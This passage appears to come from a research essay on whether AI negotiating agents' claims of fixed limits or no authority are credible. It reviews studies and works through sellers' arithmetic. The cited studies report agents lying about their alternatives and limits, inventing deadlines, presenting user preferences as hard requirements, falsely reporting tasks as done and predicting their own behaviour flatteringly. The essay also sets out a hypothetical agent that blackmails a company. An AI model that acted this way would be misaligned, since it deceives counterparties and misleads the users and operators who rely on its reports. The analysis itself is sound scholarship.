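More recent work suggests that language models can adopt these tactics without a direct order, and sometimes recognize them when an opponent uses them. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) gave models different personalities in a game of buying and selling. One model's private plan was to "act desperate" so that the buyer would feel he was getting a good deal. Another wrote that its opponent's emotional appeal "seems like a negotiation tactic" and planned a low counter-offer.

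In another piece of private reasoning, the model responded more as a madman would hope. It considered pressing its opponent for more, then noted that the opponent "might walk away out of desperation or dignity". Neither motive involves weighing the value of the deal. A negotiator who seems ready to give up a good bargain out of pride can therefore win a better one, unless the other side decides the pride is an act. These are single remarks, so they show that language models can respond in either way, but not how often they do.

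Some models also invent constraints or alternatives. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some made false claims about their best alternative to a deal, such as another offer, and that a small OpenAI model did this the most. A buyer who says "I have a better offer elsewhere" is claiming that he can afford to walk away, which may be a sane choice. Like a claim to have lost control, this claim is useful only if the seller believes it, and the seller can sometimes ask to see the other offer.

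Anger between language models could make deals less likely, as insults did in Bianchi's experiment. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) measures the effect of an assigned emotion on how often language models reach a deal, at what price and how steeply they concede. The price alone would be misleading because it leaves out failed negotiations. Suppose an angry buyer saves £30 but reaches a deal in only one negotiation out of five, while a calm buyer saves £10 in nine out of ten. The angry buyer saves £6 on average and the calm buyer £9. According to the 2026 paper on affective perception, unmanaged anger often leads to deadlock, whereas compassion can help the two sides agree.

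## Whether an AI agent's claim to a fixed policy would be believed

An AI agent is a language model that acts for somebody, for example by negotiating or paying. Its operator, the person or organisation that deploys it, can instruct, alter or stop it. A company that uses an agent to buy its supplies can have it tell every seller that its price is final, and the seller has to decide whether the agent really cannot pay more.

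In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use the term "commitment tactics" for attempts to force a concession by presenting a position as fixed or as beyond the negotiator's authority to change. They trace the idea to a 1956 article by Schelling. An AI agent can say that its policy is fixed, that its operator gave it no authority to concede, or that it cannot stop something it has already begun.

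### What would make each claim true

| What the agent says | What would make it true | Who could check | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My policy is fixed and nothing you say can change it" | Training or instructions that make it refuse whatever the other side offers | The operator, by testing it | The operator, by rewriting the instructions or changing the model |
| "My operator gave me no authority to move" | A limit in its instructions or in the payment system | Anyone who can reach the operator and trusts the answer | The operator, often within minutes |
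| "I cannot stop what has begun" | A process that keeps running and that the agent has no means of cancelling | Whoever runs the computers | The operator or the hosting company, unless the act is already complete |

An operator can instruct an agent to be firm. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of negotiation among several language models, includes an instruction of this kind. It describes the agent as a hard bargainer that should give no weight to repeated offers or the passage of time, but should prefer a tolerable deal to no deal. An agent with these instructions could sound immovable and still settle, and the other side could not know this without reading the instructions.

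An agent can also seem flexible when its policy is fixed. In an experiment in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), researchers told some agents to keep making proposals but never accept one, and none did. Yet agents built on GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok-3 kept revising their own offers in 63% to 87% of runs, while those built on Claude never revised theirs. Anyone bargaining with the first three would have taken the changing offers as a sign that a deal was possible.

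An AI agent's claim that it has no authority to pay more is often true, because operators have good reason to limit what agents can spend. The limit is firmest when it is enforced outside the model, for example by a payment card that declines charges above a set amount, because the seller cannot raise it by persuading the model. The operator can still raise it, so the seller can ask to deal with the operator. If the operator cannot be reached before the sale closes, the limit is effectively fixed.

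Agents also overstate their limits. Pan and colleagues call it "preference hardening" when an agent presents its user's preference as a requirement. For example, if a user would rather not spend more than $500, the agent might tell the seller that the user can't, which is the same message the seller would get if the limit were real.

An agent's ability to stop what it has begun depends partly on whether anything is running. A chatbot normally runs only when somebody writes to it, so if it promises to send a reminder tomorrow but has no scheduling tool, it won't send one. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested such promises with 293 requests. Without tools or information about their own set-up, four small open-weight models made an impossible promise or falsely reported the task as done in 45.9% of responses, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%.

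Tang and colleagues note that developers rarely tell a model what will keep running after its reply. An agent may therefore be honestly mistaken about which processes it has started and whether anyone can stop them. Some agents also invent deadlines. In one of Pan and colleagues' negotiations, an agent told its own user that it would finalise a deal unless the user objected within two minutes, though the game had no time limit.

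### A seller's arithmetic

Suppose a machine part costs the seller 50 to produce, and a buying agent offers 60 and calls this its hard limit. If the seller accepts, his profit is 10. If he holds out and the claim is false, he sells for 70 and his profit is 20. If he holds out and the claim is true, there is no sale and he earns nothing.

Let p be the chance that the claim is true. Holding out earns the seller 20 × (1 − p) on average, so he should accept when

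10 ≥ 20 × (1 − p), which is the same as p ≥ 50%.

This critical risk is far above the 1% in Ellsberg's kind of threat, because losing the sale would cost the seller only twice as much as the concession.

The agent needs less belief if it asks for less.

| Limit the agent states | Seller's profit if he accepts | How likely the claim must be for him to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 5 | 75% |
| 60 | 10 | 50% |
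| 65 | 15 | 25% |
| 69 | 19 | 5% |

The seller can also be more sceptical if he has another buyer. If that buyer would pay 58, losing this sale would leave the seller with a profit of 8 instead of nothing, and he should accept 60 only if he is at least 83% sure that the limit is real.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 buying agents cannot pay more than 60, but all 100 say they can't. The seller learns nothing from the claim, just as in the example where every leader claimed to be mad, so he should put the chance that it is true at 40%. Holding out then earns him 12 on average, so he holds out. A 40% chance is 80 times the 0.5% suspicion of madness in that earlier example, but it is still too low to win the buyer a discount.

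### Why a machine's firmness might count

People are used to software that cannot make exceptions, such as ticket machines, so an agent's claim to be inflexible starts out far more plausible than a president's claim to be mad. But a seller who knows that the agent is a language model should find the claim less convincing. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents based on GPT-4o tended to make conciliatory offers that the other side was likely to accept.

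The seller also cannot shame an agent or tire it out, whereas a human buyer may be embarrassed by a low offer or want to go home. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had business students bargain with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. When the only issue was the price of a property, GPT-5 took about 60% of the gains. In a job negotiation with several issues, neither side did clearly better. GPT-5 may have done better on price because it was harder to wear down, or simply because it chose better offers.

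An operator may run thousands of copies of an agent, and the copies can share one reputation. If each bluff has a 1% chance of public exposure, a negotiator who bluffs once will probably get away with it, but an operator whose copies bluff a thousand times will almost certainly be caught. The operator therefore has a reason to make the agents' stated limits real. Sellers could then learn that these agents never pay more than they say they will, much as the rivals of Kreps and Wilson's shop owner learn to expect a price war. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) also lists a reliable history among the things that can make cheap talk credible.

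Such a record in one kind of deal may not predict how the agent will behave in another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had language models announce their moves in six different games. The same model could always make the move it had announced in one game and almost never do so in another. An operator can also replace the model without changing the agent's name, so sellers would do better to track the operator's record than the agent's.

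A stated limit might influence another language model even if that model does not believe it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agreements between language models depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on what each side valued. If that pattern holds, an agent that opens with "60 is my limit" could pull the price towards 60 by naming the number first. This is an inference from their result, and the effect would not make the claim credible.

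One transcript in *Who Should Know What?* (2026) shows that an agent can fail to defend its own price limit. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 bargained over an item that cost the seller 35 and was worth 41.4 to the buyer. The seller asked for 70, and the buyer offered 32. The seller replied, truthfully, that 32 was below its cost and asked for 55. The buyer accepted, paying 13.6 more than the item was worth to it.

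### Why the same words might count for nothing

Negotiating agents often mislead each other. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five language models bargain over groceries, each with a private price limit. In some games one agent knew both limits and the other knew only its own. A judge model scored the better-informed agent's honesty about its limit from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies and 2 meant keeping quiet without lying. The average scores were all between 1.0 and 1.3, mostly because the agents made misleading statements.

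The judge also scored how readily the less-informed agents accepted claims they could not check, and their scores were slightly on the trusting side of the midpoint. When neither agent knew the other's limit, nearly all the average scores were on the sceptical side. This second case is closer to the position of the seller of the machine part.

The misleading statements did not help whoever made them. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer usually got the better deal, taking about 70% of the available gains in games between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The buyer made low offers because it did not know the seller's limit, and the seller conceded. A seller facing a claimed hard limit might therefore do well to ask for a high price and spend less effort checking whether the claim is true.

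Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether deception helps, and any advantage seems to be small. Zhu and colleagues found that some models lied much more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of lying was about 50%, compared with 23% when there were several issues to trade. They suggest that haggling over a price relies on claims nobody can check, such as those about costs, urgency or quotes from elsewhere. Models that lied more than their opponents got a slightly larger share, about two percentage points for a typical difference in lying. Pan and colleagues found no link between payouts and misbehaviour such as false claims of urgency.

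An operator can also tell his own agent to ignore such claims. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) reproduces instructions for an agent to treat the other side's credentials, emotional appeals and claims of urgency as negotiating tactics. A selling agent with similar instructions would presumably ignore a hard limit even when it was real. If the buying agent were told to ignore repeated offers, the two could miss a sale at 60 that both operators wanted.

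Without such instructions, the effect of a claim may depend on which model receives it. Shi and colleagues found that some models treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk. The resulting differences in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

In theory, a program could prove its commitment by letting the other side read its code. *Conditional Recall* (2025) traces this idea to the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz and notes that the proof can fail if the other side cannot inspect all the code or if somebody can change it afterwards. Both problems affect language models. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of rules, and an operator can edit their instructions between messages.

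### What a model's word about itself is worth

An agent that claims nothing can change its mind is predicting its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether language models do this well by measuring how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations and asking the models to predict the results. One evaluation measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when somebody pushed back.

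When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no relation to what they did. The average correlation was 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models almost always predicted that they would not give in to pushback. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject, but it did give in, more often in some subjects than in others.

Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same models what "capable AI agents in general" would do, the answers predicted each model's behaviour about as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The models seemed to be describing AI assistants in general with a flattering bias, since they predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent. The most advanced models were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller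 ones.

Caving in an argument about facts differs from conceding on price, but the result suggests that a seller would learn very little from an agent's claim that it never gives way. He would learn more from how similar agents have behaved. In the same study, the average measured behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour (correlation 0.53) far better than the model's own account did.

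Other research is less pessimistic. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes answer questions about their internal states accurately, though it is unclear how far this extends to natural conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports mixed evidence that models have privileged access to their own states.

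A model's report about itself can also be correct by luck, so *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) requires that the report be accurate and arise from the process it describes. An agent that always says its limit is fixed will be right whenever its operator has fixed one, but it will say the same thing when the operator has not.

These findings weaken an agent's claim to a fixed policy more than its claim to have no authority. An agent can report that its instructions set a limit of 60 by reading them, without any insight into its own workings. It may still misreport them, and it may not know what its operator would agree to if asked.

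### Asking again

The seller of the machine part can test the claim by asking for 70 and, if the agent refuses, going back to 60. The test is free if the offer of 60 stays open. It is risky if an agent with a real limit might leave. Let r be the chance that such an agent leaves for good after one refusal. The seller should then accept 60 at once only if

p ≥ 1/(1 + r).

If the agent is certain to leave, the seller should test its claim unless he is at least 50% sure that it is true, which is the original threshold. If there is only a 25% chance that the agent leaves, the threshold rises to 80%. An operator who wants sellers to take his agent's limit seriously should therefore have it walk away after one refusal, and accept that he will lose some purchases.

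Language models sometimes give up a position they are meant to hold when people resist it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which models had to argue for false statements. The models conceded in 11.0% of conversations with people who disagreed at the start and in 2.6% of those with people who agreed. But in one experiment they conceded in none of 702 conversations. These were arguments about facts, so the rates are weak evidence about prices, but they suggest that a few refusals do not prove a limit is real.

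Language models may also be poor at testing whether a counterpart's policy is really fixed. *LLM Rationalis?* found that about 30% of human strategies involved active listening and probing questions, compared with less than 5% for every model studied. Even a patient seller can misread the other side's behavior, since some agents revised their offers while under orders never to accept a deal.

### Whether an agent can promise to stop

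So far the seller has risked only a lost sale. If an agent threatens to do harm, the target must also believe that complying will prevent the harm. The theory of threats suggests how this would apply to AI agents, but these conclusions are inferences that no experiment seems to have tested.

Suppose an agent threatens to publish a company's customer records unless the company pays. Payment would cost the company 1 and publication would cost it 100. If the agent follows a fixed rule, "pay and I stop", the company might estimate a 90% chance of publication if it refuses and 5% if it pays. Leaving aside that payment encourages other blackmailers, it should pay. If nobody controls the agent, the chance might be 90% either way. Payment would then achieve nothing, and the company should instead spend its money on cutting off the agent's access or getting the hosting company to shut it down.

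In McManus's terms, the fixed rule resembles an obsession with a single issue, while the uncontrolled agent resembles a leader who may attack no matter what anyone does. A simple rule might reassure the target more than a leader's promise would, because a program that does only one thing will not make further demands. But its operator can start another copy with a new demand, so the target needs the operator's assurance as well.

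The agent's promises may be worthless. If it keeps no memory between conversations, it cannot ensure that it will never ask for money again. Tang and colleagues also point out that one agent cannot directly commit another.

The claim "I cannot stop what has begun" is a poor way to demand anything, because if it is true without exception, the target has no reason to comply. To be useful, the claim must include a condition, such as that the process will stop only if the target pays. The target must then believe both that the process will continue without payment and that payment will end it.

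A target with other options may avoid the agent. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people divide 12 points in groups of three, where any two players could make a deal without the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but all the players were people. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less than those labelled as human, mostly because they got worse terms in the deals they joined. They were also in fewer of the final agreements (83.5%, compared with 88.2%).

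The gap appeared whether the instructions described the AI as independent or as acting for a person. None of these players claimed a fixed policy, so the experiment does not test the effect of such a claim, but it does show that looking like a machine was no advantage in itself. In a group of three, a player who seems immovable may only give the other two a reason to make a deal with each other.

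### The operator who says he cannot restrain it

An operator could warn the other side that his agent is out of control and that they should meet its demands. He would have the same role as Nixon's aides, and like them he might be more believable than the one he speaks for. Saying this may lose him customers and expose him to lawsuits, so an honest operator has reason not to say it lightly.

The agent's operator profits if the other side pays, and he normally has ways to stop the agent. He can revoke its passwords, close its payment account or stop paying for the computers it runs on. If he cannot stop it, his bank or the hosting company may be able to. The target can ask what he has tried. If he has tried nothing, he is choosing to let the agent continue, and the threat is his own.

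The 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted outside their authority make it more plausible that an operator has imperfect control of his agent. They also make an agent's claim that it will keep to a fixed policy less believable.

An operator who says his agent's policy is fixed also lacks the outside confirmation that backed the automated threat in Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys. Even if the target believes him, it may fight back rather than comply. In Payne's simulated crises, language models fought back more often than they complied.

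An operator who wants a believable limit has better options than claiming to be helpless. He could have a bank cap the agent's spending at 60 and require a week's notice before anyone raises the cap. A seller who must sell within the week and can confirm the arrangement with the bank would then have to take 60 or find another buyer. The cap works like the house buyer's bet in Schelling's example, and it has the same weakness if the bank will make exceptions.

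### An experiment that would settle more

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether people or other agents believe an AI agent's claim to a fixed policy, and whether the claim wins it better terms. Pan and colleagues come closest. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games, varying whether one agent had a simulated user to consult. Agents with an active user earned 13.7% more on average, but the gain disappeared when the user gave only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you". Having a user to answer to was therefore no advantage by itself, though this does not show what happens when an agent tells the other side that it must follow a fixed policy.

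A direct test could use the sale of the machine part. Sellers with a cost of 50 would receive an offer of 60 from a buying agent whose true limit was 60 in half the cases and 70 in the rest. Researchers would randomly assign the agent to say nothing about a limit, to say that its policy was fixed, or to say that its operator had given it no authority to go higher. They would pay sellers according to their profits and for accurately estimating the chance that 60 was the agent's true limit.

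The test should also vary the evidence behind the claim. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests based on game theory, has wording for a bare statement of intent, a statement from somebody with a record of keeping commitments, and a legally binding contract with independent checks. If sellers accepted 60 no more often after a bare claim than after silence, but more often after a verified one, they would be giving the words alone little weight and responding to the commitment. Detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60% would take nearly 400 sellers for each version.

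Some sellers should be people and others language models, and some should have time to ask again. Another version could let the human operators choose what their agents say and keep part of the profit. Without that reward for bluffing, sellers might learn to trust a claim they would soon learn to ignore in a real market. Separate trials, with a larger loss and a promise to stop, could test whether a fixed rule reassures people more than an agent nobody controls.
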